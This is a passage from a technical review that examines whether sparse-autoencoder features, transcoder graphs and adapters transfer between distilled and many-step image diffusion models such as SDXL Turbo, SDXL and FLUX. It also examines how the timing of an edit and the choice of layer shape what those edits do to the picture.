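The first test of transfer was whether the SAEs could reconstruct activations from longer runs. The usual measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It was incomplete even in the one-step setting. The team also replaced each block's update with its reconstruction and measured how much the picture changed:

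| Block | Explained variance, 10 active features | Change in picture (LPIPS) | Explained variance, 20 active features | Change in picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 74% | 0.258 | 79% | 0.219 |
| mid.0 | 59% | 0.163 | 67% | 0.133 |
| up.0.0 | 64% | 0.162 | 71% | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | 67% | 0.145 | 74% | 0.110 |

The block with the best reconstruction, down.2.1, also had the largest change in the picture. Errors there probably affect the picture more because the block governs composition. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the unreconstructed part matters.

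For the transfer test, the team allowed 160 active features per position and generated 100 images with each model. They report that explained variance stayed high at every step, both in four-step Turbo and in 20-step runs of SDXL. SDXL makes larger images, so the team applied SAEs trained on a 16 by 16 grid to a 32 by 32 grid. It is impressive that the SAEs worked on a different network, a larger image size and noise levels absent from their training.

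However, 160 active features make this an easy test. By a rough calculation (not from the paper), the 160 best-matching directions in a dictionary of 5,120 random ones can reconstruct about 40% of a random vector of 1,280 numbers, the length of these activations. A fairer comparison would be with an SAE of the same size trained on SDXL at the same step. If it did no better than the Turbo SAE, the case for a shared dictionary would be much stronger.

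Lei and Yao come close to making this comparison. Their shared dictionary explained 60% of the variance over SDXL's 50 steps, and the Turbo SAEs explained 51%. But they ran the Turbo SAEs on one-step Turbo, so the two figures come from different SAEs on different models and are weak evidence about transfer. Their figure for down.2.1 was 44%, well below the 74% to 79% in the table, perhaps because the prompts and SAE settings differed.

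Surkov and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the SAE coefficients at neighbouring steps. The set of active features settled quickly and then overlapped heavily from one step to the next. This agrees with the redundancy that ReSAE's developers measured in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it doesn't show that the first and last steps use the same features. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, so five such changes in the same direction would remove all the overlap. SDXL shows some drift of this kind, since the features most associated with a concept in down.2.1 gradually change over the run.

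A dictionary learned from pure noise works on images that are almost finished, likely because a one-step student has to produce both layout and textures from pure noise, so its activations probably include features for both. If so, an SAE trained on only the first step of SDXL would transfer less well to later steps. An SAE trained on the first recorded timestep of Stable Diffusion 1.5 steered images about as well as the alternatives, which is some evidence against this explanation. But steering and reconstruction tests can give different results, and nobody seems to have tried the experiment on SDXL.

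### The same vector at different steps

The researchers applied edits with opposite signs to SDXL's two guidance passes, the method that had worked best for the tiger texture. Someone who applied the same edit to both passes might have concluded that distillation had not preserved the feature.

The team then varied when they applied the edit in 25-step runs, using nine windows: steps 0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20 and 20–25, and from steps 0, 5, 10 and 15 to the end. Their website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, lets visitors move the start of the edit and compare the results. The published examples include pictures of a pirate and a cat and cover seven features, including a tiger texture, a cartoon look, a beard, ears and one that makes a scene look "evil".

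These edits use exactly the same vector in every window, unlike the three-stage edits of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so a poor match between separately trained dictionaries can't explain a difference between early and late edits. The examples show such differences, including the later start of up.0.1 features. The effect of a feature learned without time can therefore still depend on when it is applied in a many-step model.

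This suggests that the feature vector doesn't encode when the feature has its effect, which agrees with the approximation Lei and Yao derived for small edits. A researcher therefore can't read that timing from a dictionary alone, even one trained on every timestep.

The difference between blocks is less certain. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not score them. They also applied the cartoon and evil features from down.2.1 to the whole grid, but the tiger and giraffe textures from up.0.1 to only parts of the subject. The difference in these examples could therefore come from the block or from the size of the edited area, since an edit to the whole grid has more opportunity to change the picture early on. Applying features from both blocks to the same area would separate the two explanations.

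The windowed edits also used the team's first working SAEs, which allowed 10 active features, whereas the reconstruction test used the later ones, which allowed 160. The two results support each other only if both sets of SAEs learned much the same features. That is plausible but not certain, because the number of active features affects which features an SAE learns.

### Moving features between runs

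RIEBench gives the best measured evidence of transfer from one step to four, because Surkov and colleagues ran it on four-step Turbo with the one-step SAEs. In one of its prompt pairs, the source prompt describes a leopard on a rock and the target prompt describes a bird on a rock. After both runs, a segmentation model outlines the animal in each picture.

The next task is to choose the features that distinguish the leopard. For each feature $\rho$, the method averages the activation over the four steps and over the outlined area, which gives $s_\rho^{\mathrm{src}}$ for the source (the leopard) and $s_\rho^{\mathrm{tgt}}$ for the target (the bird). It then ranks the features by the difference in their shares of the total:

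$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\mathrm{src}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\mathrm{src}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\mathrm{tgt}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\mathrm{tgt}}}.$$

A third run uses the bird prompt again, but adds the features with the highest scores and subtracts those with the lowest. The benchmark compares the result with the original bird picture using LPIPS, and with the leopard prompt using CLIP similarity. A good edit raises the CLIP similarity a lot while changing the picture only a little. The prompts come from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark. The researchers checked the first 50 examples in each of nine categories by hand and kept 296, with category totals ranging from 20 for pose changes to 47 for style changes.

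They compared SAE features with transferring individual neurons from the same blocks and with steering, which transfers the blocks' whole updates. In an earlier version of the paper, SAE features did best in eight of the nine categories, as mentioned in the previous section. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, SAE features and steering did about equally well. Both beat neurons at changing content, colour, material and style, but neurons were better at large edits that changed one object into another. None of the methods could reliably change a pose, and attempts to delete an object often made it reappear elsewhere in the picture.

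Transferring SAE features still needed far fewer components than transferring neurons. The team transferred 40 to 640 features, compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, so each setting used 320 times as many neurons as features. The largest neuron transfer included every neuron in the four blocks, while 640 features are about 3% of the combined dictionaries.

Steering is the most useful comparison for transfer, because it takes its activations directly from the four-step run and uses nothing learned from one-step images. If the one-step dictionaries had missed much of what these edits need, the SAE features should have done worse than steering. But the two would match to some extent anyway, because the SAE edit approaches the steering edit, apart from the reconstruction error, as more features are transferred. The edits with only a few dozen features are therefore better evidence that individual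 features still work in the four-step run.

RIEBench does not measure when these features act, since the edits run through all four steps. The paper also evaluates FLUX.1[schnell] but has no equivalent score for SDXL. Transfer between student and teacher therefore has less quantitative support than transfer between two ways of running the student.

### FLUX

Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 18 of FLUX.1[schnell], again using only one-step generations. They sampled a tenth of the image positions from a million prompts, and the SAE had 12,288 features with 20 active at a time. They then used the features in four-step schnell and in 25-step runs of FLUX.1[dev]. The features appear to work in both, but the only evidence is example images.

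There are two reasons to be careful with the examples from dev. Schnell's developers have not disclosed its teacher, so dev may be a close relative of schnell rather than the model it was distilled from. The editing method is also unusually forceful, because it adds the feature vector to the output of layer 18 and of every later layer, about 40 places. The edits therefore show that the second half of dev responds to the vector, but not that layer 18 of dev uses it as layer 18 of schnell does.

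Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, independently trained SAEs on one-step schnell. They too found nameable features that could steer images. In their examples, they added a feature during the first five of seven steps, because adding it at every step produced visible artefacts. Since the SAEs were trained on pure noise, these features also worked at noise levels outside their training data. Comparing five edited steps with seven doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because editing more steps also makes the total edit larger.

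Two of their observations affect how to read a transfer experiment. First, a feature's effect can depend on the prompt even within one model. Their anime-style feature worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person", so a feature that fails in a teacher on one or two prompts may still be intact. Second, activations in schnell grew up to about tenfold over the run, so a vector added at constant strength makes up a smaller part of the activation in later steps. A weak late effect may therefore have more to do with scale than with the feature's meaning. If SDXL's activations also change in size, the windowed edits have the same problem.

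Shabalin and colleagues name intermediate timesteps and the comparison between schnell and dev as questions for future work.

### Transferring adapters instead of features

Other evidence comes from adapters, small sets of weights that people train to customise an image generator. In the common low-rank form, an adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $BA$. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes from $Wx$ to

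$$(W+BA)\,x = Wx + BAx.$$

If distillation changes $W$ to $W'$, the adapter still adds $BAx'$, where $x'$ is the student's activation. It should work in the student if $x'$ resembles the teacher's activation $x$ and later layers respond similarly to the added vector. Adapter transfer therefore tests whether the two models' activations are compatible, without an SAE.

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, trained adapters on SDXL and inserted them into four models distilled from it, without retraining. Some were Concept Sliders, which strengthen or weaken an attribute such as age. The others were made with Custom Diffusion and DreamBooth, which teach a model a new subject or style. The table gives the percentage change in CLIP score from the original image to the edited one; higher numbers mean a stronger effect. LCM is the latent consistency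 version of SDXL.

| Model using the adapter | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style | Average (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.8 |
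| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 28.9 |

On average, the adapters kept between 87% and 103% of their original effect across students made by different methods. This is the best evidence that compatibility does not depend on one particular kind of distillation. The paper calls the variation between students minor, which is fair for the averages but not for every adapter. The smile slider had 71% of its original effect in Lightning and 170% in Turbo. The table covers only six concepts and gives no margins of error, so ranking the distillation methods from it would be unwise.

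A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a better edit. It measures how far the picture moved toward the description, but not how much else changed. The smile slider's large effect in Turbo could be a stronger smile or a general distortion that happens to match the prompt better. Training an adapter on each student and testing it on the same student would help show how strong the effect can be in that student.

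Transfer also worked in the other direction. Gandikota and Bau trained sliders and customisation adapters on distilled models and used them in SDXL, though they show this only with example images. They left out LCM because they had difficulty training adapters on it.

An adapter is less specific than an SAE feature. It can change many layers at once, and it can be used without identifying which activations produce the smile. These results are therefore evidence that student and teacher have broadly similar internal representations, but they don't show that any particular SAE feature has the same role in both.

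### Why the directions survive

The most likely explanation is that the student starts as a copy of the teacher. The procedure in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023), the predecessor of DMD2, makes this especially clear. It removes the timestep input and sets the student $G_\theta$ equal to the teacher $\mu_{\mathrm{base}}$ at the noisiest of its $T$ timesteps:

$$G_\theta(z) = \mu_{\mathrm{base}}(z,\,T-1).$$

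Before training, the student's features are the same as those of the teacher's first step. Training turns a network that predicts a blurry image into one that produces a finished picture. The transfer results suggest that training mostly reuses the existing directions, though it could in principle rearrange the activations completely.

Surkov and colleagues expect the same to hold for ordinary fine-tuning, which also starts from existing weights. They suggest that their SAEs should work on most of the 8,700 adaptations of SDXL that were on Hugging Face in October 2025, and their FLUX features on most of the 36,000 adaptations of FLUX.1[dev]. They have not tested this. In support, they cite research in which probes that take a model's weights as input worked across models fine-tuned from the same base, but not across models trained from different random starting points.

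If directions carry over because the models share starting weights, a few-step generator trained from scratch, such as the original MeanFlow, should have its own directions, even if its pictures look much like another model's. No published study appears to transfer SAE features or probes between a many-step model and a consistency or average-velocity model, although such work could easily exist under another name. The closest result is the LCM row in the adapter table, which suggests that consistency distillation leaves the directions usable.

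Even a student that starts with a copy of its teacher's weights may lose some features, because it has to do in one pass what the teacher does in dozens. Yin and colleagues found SDXL difficult to distil into a single step, and attribute this partly to the student's limited capacity. The students that work with SDXL's adapters produce less varied pictures than SDXL from the same prompt, so a model can keep its concepts and still use them differently.

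### What a good reconstruction can hide

An SAE can miss many features and still explain most of the variance. In an extreme case, Shabalin and colleagues' first SAEs on schnell explained more than 60% of the variance with over 99% of their features permanently inactive, because a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. The SAEs learned a broad range of features only after the team rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, which reduced the inactive share to below 30%.

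Features that exist only at certain noise levels could go missing in the same way. Suppose that halfway through an SDXL run, when fur begins to form, a feature for the direction of the hairs accounts for 3% of the variance. One-step Turbo may produce fur without that feature. An SAE trained on Turbo would then not learn it, but could still explain 90% of the variance in SDXL's activations at that step. The missing feature would be part of the unexplained 10%, and the score would not show that it was missing.

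A comparison that starts from Turbo's dictionary can therefore show that a Turbo feature fails in SDXL, but it can't find features that only SDXL has. Finding those would require training SAEs on SDXL at many noise levels and looking for features with no counterpart in Turbo. Another option is a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models at once. Shabalin and colleagues propose this for schnell and dev. It would show which features matter for reconstructing only one of the two models.

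Successful edits have a similar limit. If adding Turbo's tiger vector to SDXL produces stripes, SDXL can respond to that vector, but it might still draw its own tigers using other features. To show that SDXL uses the feature, one would have to find it active on tigers in ordinary runs and remove the stripes by suppressing it. Most of the published edits in SDXL add a feature. One subtracts the beard feature from the pirate, but a single example can't establish that the labels hold generally. The team ran all of its larger tests of specificity and sensitivity on Turbo.

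There is good evidence that the two models share feature directions, because it comes from SAEs, adapters and several distillation methods. The evidence that feature labels carry over is reasonable but less complete. Neither establishes that features act at the same stage of generation in both models. A texture feature can work in Turbo's only pass and in the later windows of SDXL, but that doesn't show which steps would matter in a four-step run. Measuring that requires editing each step separately.

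## What does the timing of an intervention show when there are four steps?

With four steps, a researcher can still compare early edits with late ones. In the experiments so far, early edits largely determine what the picture contains, while late ones change little. Some of these experiments rescale a few features at chosen steps, and others replace the whole network for part of the run. None tests the middle of the run separately, which is where style edits worked best in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

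### Tracing a feature to its sources

The feature experiments come from *DifFRACT*, which studies four-step FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders. Each transcoder imitates one feed-forward layer, predicting its output from its input $x$ through a sparse set of features $z$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_{\mathrm{mod}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{y}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{mod}}$ is the input after the same kind of timestep adjustment as in TIDE. Because the transcoder replaces the layer's nonlinear computation, a researcher can calculate how much a feature in one block contributes to a feature in a later block. The team trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks.

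Giving the transcoder the timestep made little difference in the image stream, as with the SAEs described earlier, but it mattered in the text stream. Without the timestep, the error in one block doubled, and in another the transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error.

A graph begins with one target feature at one image position and one denoising step. The team runs the model once, then holds its nonlinear parts fixed: the attention pattern, the normalising constants and the set of active features. What remains is linear, so the target's value before the ReLU, $h^*$, is a constant plus a sum of contributions:

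$$h^* = b + \sum_{\mathrm{src}} A_{\mathrm{src}}.$$

For an earlier feature, $A_{\mathrm{src}}$ is the feature's activation multiplied by how strongly its output vector raises or lowers the target. The noisy image, the embedded prompt and the transcoders' errors also contribute. The method repeats the calculation for the most influential sources and removes weak connections.

The graph only partly explains one feature, and it does not explain the whole picture. For image-stream targets, earlier features account for about 46% of the quantity to be explained and error terms for about 30%. The team also removed single features from the unmodified model and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation averaged 0.68, so the graphs are a fair but imprecise guide to which features influence which others.

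### From text to image

The team traced 20 image-stream features at each of the four steps and calculated how much of the total attribution came from each stream. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. They then repeated the analysis on two many-step models at matching noise levels. The table gives the image stream's share, with the step number in brackets.

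| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell], 4 steps | FLUX.1[dev], 50 steps | Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% (1) | 22.1% (1) | 8.5% (1) |
| About 0.75 | 71.4% (2) | 80.4% (20) | 31.0% (21) |
| About 0.5 | 88.9% (3) | 89.2% (34) | 43.8% (30) |
| About 0.25 | 94.6% (4) | 93.9% (43) | 63.9% (36) |

Each graph covers a single pass, so anything the prompt added to the image at earlier steps counts towards the image stream. A text share of 5.4% therefore doesn't mean that the prompt had little effect on the picture.

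The two FLUX models are very similar. Most of the difference at the first step comes from six targets that are barely active there in dev. For the other 14, the image share starts at 11.8% in dev and 10.3% in schnell. Dev shows the same shift over 50 steps, so the shift is probably tied to the noise level and not created by few-step distillation. Schnell covers noise levels from 1 to 0.75 in one step, while dev takes 19. More graphs could show where in those 19 steps the change occurs in dev, but this isn't possible for schnell because it has no steps in between.

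Stable Diffusion 3.5 moves in the same direction but more slowly. The number of steps probably isn't the reason, because dev has even more steps and still matches schnell. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a different architecture, with 24 joint blocks, and the first 13 have an extra attention operation for the image alone. The models also differ in guidance. Schnell uses none, dev takes the guidance strength as an input, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses classifier-free guidance, though its graphs cover only the prompted pass. The three models were also trained differently, and each needed its own transcoders and choice of target features. The Stable Diffusion graphs are the least complete, which is another reason not to rely much on the exact percentages.

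### Removing a cat early or late

To test whether the shift affects the image, *DifFRACT* edited a group of text-stream features that are active on the word "cat". It multiplied their activations by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two, for 12 prompts with three random seeds each. Editing the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images (72.2%), while editing the last two removed it from none. Three annotators compared each edited image with the original without knowing which edit had produced it.

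The early and late edits had clearly different effects, but multiplying a feature by −30 does much more than remove it, because it pushes the activation hard in the opposite direction. The early result therefore shows that a strong push away from "cat" can prevent a cat, not that these features are necessary for drawing one. The late result is more impressive because even a push this large did nothing. However, the size of the push depends on the feature's natural activation, so if the cat features are weaker in the last two steps, the late edit was weaker too. Adding the same fixed vector at every step would avoid this problem.

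A more serious limit is that both edits act on the text stream. In the graphs, image-stream features take very little directly from the text stream by the last two steps, so a late text-stream edit was already expected to fail. A late edit to a cat feature in the image stream might still work. *DifFRACT* concludes that semantic interventions work when applied early, which is broader than this experiment supports. The same distinction came up for many-step models, where a late change to the prompt can fail even if a late change to a feature would succeed.

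Testing two of the ten possible windows showed a contrast, but not whether intervening in the first step alone would be enough. The large change in attribution between the first and second steps suggests that the first step might account for most of the effect. The later steps may still matter, because they could restore a weakened cat. Another experiment used prompts such as "a room without a cat", for which the model usually drew a cat anyway. Suppressing cat features at the same strength in all four steps removed the cat from all 80 images. Because the two experiments used different prompts, the gap between 72% and 100% is only weak evidence that the later steps matter.

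The team did not repeat the timed edits on the two many-step models. Only the graphs allow a comparison across step counts, and they leave out FLUX's last three double-stream blocks and all its single-stream blocks.

### When the layout becomes visible

Gandikota and Bau compared students and teacher by projecting the final image from each step of the run. This projection is the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ from the first section, written in different notation. It can reveal things missing from the finished picture. For the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa", SDXL produced only a dog, but a projection from partway through the run shows a cat's face.

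They generated images from COCO captions and measured how different each projection looked from the finished image. The distilled models had established most of the structure after one step, while SDXL needed about 30% of its steps, or 15 in a 50-step run.

Some of this difference comes from the training, because a many-step model predicts a blur from pure noise, while a distilled student predicts a finished picture. The 30% mark is therefore when SDXL's layout becomes visible in the projection. The layout may be settled earlier, since the features at the first step in Stable Diffusion v1.4 already gave a rough idea of it.

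*Phased DMD* (2025) suggests a more specific reason why a DMD2 student fixes the image's structure so early. DMD2 training saves memory by ending each simulated run at a randomly chosen step. With four steps, about a quarter of these runs end at the first step, which trains that step to make a complete image by itself.

### Replacing the model for one step

Distilled models also tend to produce less varied pictures. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured the visual distance between pairs of images. The average distance was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for its distilled version. If the first step fixes the structure, variety might also be lost in that step.

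They tested this with a hybrid run, which uses SDXL for the first of four steps and the student for the other three. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) has a notation that makes the logic clear. It splits a few-step generator $F$ into its first step $R$ and the remaining steps $H$, so that starting noise $z$ and prompt $c$ give the image

$$F(z,c)=H\big(R(z,c),c\big).$$

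The hybrid replaces $R$ and leaves $H$ unchanged. It is a timed intervention on the model itself, whereas a feature edit would change only one direction in the activations. If the noise, prompt and later steps stay the same, any difference in the picture must come from the first step. But everything in that step changes at once, so the result doesn't identify which features reduced the variety.

| Run | Steps | FID | Average distance between images | Seconds per image |
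|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 12.74 | 0.337 | 9.22 |
| Distilled | 4 | 15.52 | 0.264 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 10.79 | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Distilled, first step skipped | 3 | 10.12 | Not given | 0.53 |

One step of SDXL was enough to restore the variety. The hybrid did slightly better than SDXL on both measures, perhaps because SDXL normally runs with guidance, which tends to make images more alike. The hybrid worked best with SDXL's guidance set close to zero. Skipping the student's first step also improved the FID, but the images matched their prompts slightly less well.

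This experiment lacks a control in which SDXL replaces a late step instead. Without it, replacing any step might have helped.

### Is it only the first step?

Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, supplied this control for another model, FLUX.2-klein, which has a four-step student and a 50-step base. They generated 500 images for each of 100 kinds of object, trained an image classifier on them from scratch, and tested it on real photographs. The classifier's accuracy measures variety only indirectly, since image quality and errors in the objects also affect it. But a narrow set of images makes poor training data, and in their comparisons accuracy broadly tracked how much of the range of real photographs the generated images covered.

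Accuracy was 43.5% when the base model ran at high noise and the student ran below a noise level of 0.85, and 26.1% when the two were swapped. Both runs used the base's 50-step schedule, so the difference comes from which model handled which part. The early, high-noise part mattered more, as Gandikota and Bau had proposed.

It is less clear that the first step alone is responsible. In another comparison, the base model denoised the image to the point where the student's second or third step begins, then the student finished it. The table includes SD-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

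| Run | FLUX.2-klein | SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Student for all four steps | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| Base up to the student's second step | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| Base up to the student's third step | 43.5% | 47.1% |
| Student with its first step skipped | 31.8% | 14.4% |

Replacing only the stretch covered by the first step gave 59% of the gain from replacing the first two in klein, and 49% in SD-Turbo. The second step therefore still affects what ends up in the set of images, so not everything important happens in the first. Skipping the first step helped one model and harmed the other, so the good result with SDXL's student doesn't generalise.

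The number of steps also has less to do with the loss of variety than it first appears. klein's many-step base reached only 23.6% with its default guidance, compared with 45.1% without guidance, so most of the gap between the student and the unguided base is already present in the guided base. The timing of guidance also matters, since guidance in just the first 10 of 50 steps caused 17.5 of the 21.4 points lost when guidance ran throughout, while guidance after step 20 caused no loss.

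Bartkowiak and colleagues then trained an adapter that changes only the student's first pass, so that it jumps straight to a partly denoised image produced by the base. Accuracy reached 43.2% with an unguided base as the target and 20.1% with a guided one. Both adapters replaced several steps with a single jump, so one pass can evidently start a varied set of pictures if its training target is varied. When a feature behaves differently in a student's first step than in its teacher's, the cause may likewise be guidance built into the student during distillation rather than the smaller number of steps.

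### Does style still have a stage of its own?

None of these experiments tests the separate middle stage that Tinaz and colleagues found for style, and some four-step generators hardly have a middle stage. The stage boundaries in Stable Diffusion v1.4 were at t = 0.6 and 0.2. These correspond to noise levels of about 0.69 and 0.36 in a flow model, by a rough calculation (not from the papers) that matches the ratio of noise to image. The next table shows how many of a generator's four passes begin in each stage.

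| Generator | Start of each pass | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Noise levels 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SD-Turbo and four-step DMD2 | Timesteps 999, 749, 499, 249 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| FLUX.2-klein | Noise levels 1, 0.96, 0.88, 0.72 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The boundaries may lie elsewhere in other models, and each pass covers a long stretch of the scale. Klein's last pass begins just above the first boundary and ends at the finished image, so it merges any middle and final stages. "The third of four steps" therefore means different things in different generators, and a result about it in one may not hold in another.

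The closest thing to a timed style edit is a single example in *DifFRACT*, with the prompt "A cat, watercolor painting". Suppressing text-stream features for watercolour in the first two steps removed the style, while suppressing them in the last two left the picture visually unchanged. The late window includes schnell's third pass, the only one that begins in the middle stage, so if the earlier result simply transferred, suppression there should have removed at least some of the style. Instead, the style and the cat responded to the same window, so the example shows no dissociation between them.

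This is weak evidence that four-step generation sets style in the early steps, along with layout. The example covers only one prompt, and the team left it out of their blind scoring because style has no simple yes-or-no test. They also didn't edit the second and third steps alone. Most importantly, the edit again acts through the text stream. Sammani and colleagues found that style has to enter the prompt early even in many-step models, including FLUX.1[dev]. A model whose image features still have a middle stage for style could therefore produce the same watercolour result.

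The features needed for a better test already exist. The same team found a watercolour feature in the image stream and traced it to five components, including features for steam, bright multicoloured images, haze and pastel colours. Rescaling all five together made the style stronger or weaker without changing the subject, but the edit was not limited to particular steps. Editing only the image-stream components, one step at a time, would show whether the style changes most at the first step or later. These results could be compared with the same edits to an image-stream feature for an object. Each feature would need only four single-step edits, so the experiment would take little compute.

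Most timed interventions in other few-step models switch adapters on and off instead of editing features. Bartkowiak and colleagues tested SDA, a published adapter meant to increase variety, on the eight-step generator Z-Image-Turbo. Classifier accuracy was 13.8% without SDA, 20.9% with it in the first two steps and 25.1% with it in all eight. Using it in the first two steps gave more than half of the benefit, and extending it to the later steps added the rest. Their own adapter did better in the first step alone than in every step, as expected, since they had trained it only for the first. Neither result distinguishes effects on style from effects on layout.

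A student whose first step doesn't aim at a finished picture would be a better place to look for a middle stage. The method in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) trains such a student. The teacher runs for $K$ steps from the starting noise $\epsilon$ to a partly denoised image $z_{\tilde{t}}$, and the student's first step learns the velocity that leads straight there:

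$$\tilde{v}=\frac{\epsilon-z_{\tilde{t}}}{1-\tilde{t}}.$$

The later steps are trained by distribution matching. Since the first step is trained to produce an unfinished image, the later steps should determine more of the picture, possibly including its style. Changing $K$ changes the first step's target, so a researcher could train several students with different values of $K$ and test whether the best step for a style edit changes too.

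## Does the order found across timesteps reappear across layers?

An order from layout to style appears across the layers of one-step SDXL Turbo, but there is little evidence that distillation moved it there from the timesteps. Surkov and colleagues proposed the link after comparing Turbo's blocks with the order that Zhang and colleagues described for many-step generation. Their preliminary hypothesis is that down.2.1 sets the overall composition, mid.0 encodes low-level semantics, up.0.0 adds details and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. The network runs the blocks in that order.

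If they are right, a feature's place in the network could partly make up for the timing evidence that a one-step generator cannot provide.

### The evidence in SDXL Turbo

The first evidence comes from an experiment in which the team switched off blocks one at a time, using five prompts and judging the pictures by eye. Removing down.2.1 changed even the size and orientation of objects and the framing of the scene. This large effect can't be due only to later blocks depending on down.2.1's output, because three of the blocks run before it and removing them mattered less.

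The second piece of evidence is a case study of the prompt "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ ...". The researchers examined the nine features with the highest average activation in each of the four most influential blocks. Several down.2.1 features matched phrases in the prompt, such as the sloth, the tuxedo and the party, and suppressing them removed strings of lights or people from the background. In up.0.0, the features were active on smaller parts, such as suit buttons, collars and the animal's lower jaw. The up.0.1 features mostly concerned lighting, shadow and fur. Some worked in both directions, so weakening one turned an area blue and strengthening it turned the area orange. In mid.0, many features marked positions, such as the left side of a face or the border of the picture, and editing them had little visible effect.

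Surkov and colleagues also measured some of these differences over many features. The second column below, calculated from their figures for strong suppression, shows how much the picture changed outside a feature's active area, as a percentage of the change inside. For the third, they turned on one feature with an empty prompt and used CLIP to compare the result with the word "texture". The last column shows how much the colours vary within a feature's active area, on a scale up to 765.

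| Block, in running order | Change outside the area, relative to inside | Similarity to "texture" | Variation in colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 78% | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | 47% | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | 36% | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | 21% | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | – | 0.13 | 90.7 |

The edits become more local from each block to the next, both at this strength and at the other three tested. This is the best quantitative support for an order across layers. Some of this trend might occur in any network, though, because an edit to an early block passes through more attention layers, which can spread it to the rest of the picture. The other two measures don't change steadily. In colour, up.0.1 differs from the other three blocks, which are nearly level.

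The third piece of evidence comes from RIEBench, which transfers features from one picture to another. The team counted how many of the selected features came from each block. Block up.0.1 supplied the most for changing colour, material, background or style, while up.0.0 supplied the most for the other edits, such as adding an object or changing a pose. Few came from mid.0 or, surprisingly, from down.2.1, which had a strong effect in the other experiments.

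The benchmark's design probably explains the low count for down.2.1. Both pictures start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so their compositions are similar and the composition features largely cancel out when the method compares the pictures. The counts therefore show which blocks' activations differ between the two pictures, but a block can have a large effect on the picture without its activations differing much. The method also ranks features from all four blocks together by activation, which favours blocks with larger values. Lei and Yao rescaled each block's activations in SDXL to avoid a similar bias. But a constant difference in scale can't explain why the leading block changes with the type of edit, so the counts are reasonable evidence that up.0.0 and up.0.1 have different roles.

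The order across blocks still matches the order over time loosely. Only three of the four blocks have a clear role, and randomly assigning three roles to those blocks would produce the expected order one time in six.

### Was the order there before distillation?

Turbo probably inherited its specialised blocks from SDXL, since it started as a copy of that model. Surkov and colleagues acknowledge that SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, citing a 2024 video tutorial by Matteo Spinelli. They also cite Voynov and colleagues, who gave different layers of a text-to-image model different prompt embeddings and found that some layers were better for controlling objects and others for style.

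In SDXL, a block's depth was already linked to when it takes effect. At least in the published examples, edits to up.0.1 start to take effect later in the run than edits to down.2.1. Lei and Yao also found that down.2.1 features decline over the run while up.0.1 features rise.

One simple explanation for both models is that every pass runs the blocks in the same order, but the image determines how much each block contributes. When the input is almost pure noise, SDXL predicts a blur, so a block that adds texture can contribute little. It can contribute more once the layout is visible. Turbo must produce layout and texture in the same pass, so all its blocks contribute in that pass. This would make the order across layers easier to notice, even if distillation didn't create it.

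Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from all three of the blocks they studied in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and saw no strong specialisation between them. This doesn't rule out specialised blocks, because a block can contain layout information without controlling the layout. A block that adds fur, for example, has to receive information about where the animal is. Tinaz and colleagues intervened only on the middle block, so their results can't show whether editing another block would have affected layout more or less.

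Kim and colleagues found differences between blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from pose through breed to texture. These differences fit an inherited order better because they appeared in photographs at fixed noise levels, without distillation or a denoising run.

### Layers in one-step transformers

A U-Net's blocks sit at different points on the down-sampling and up-sampling paths, which may be enough to give them different roles. A transformer's blocks are much more alike, so finding an order among them is more informative.

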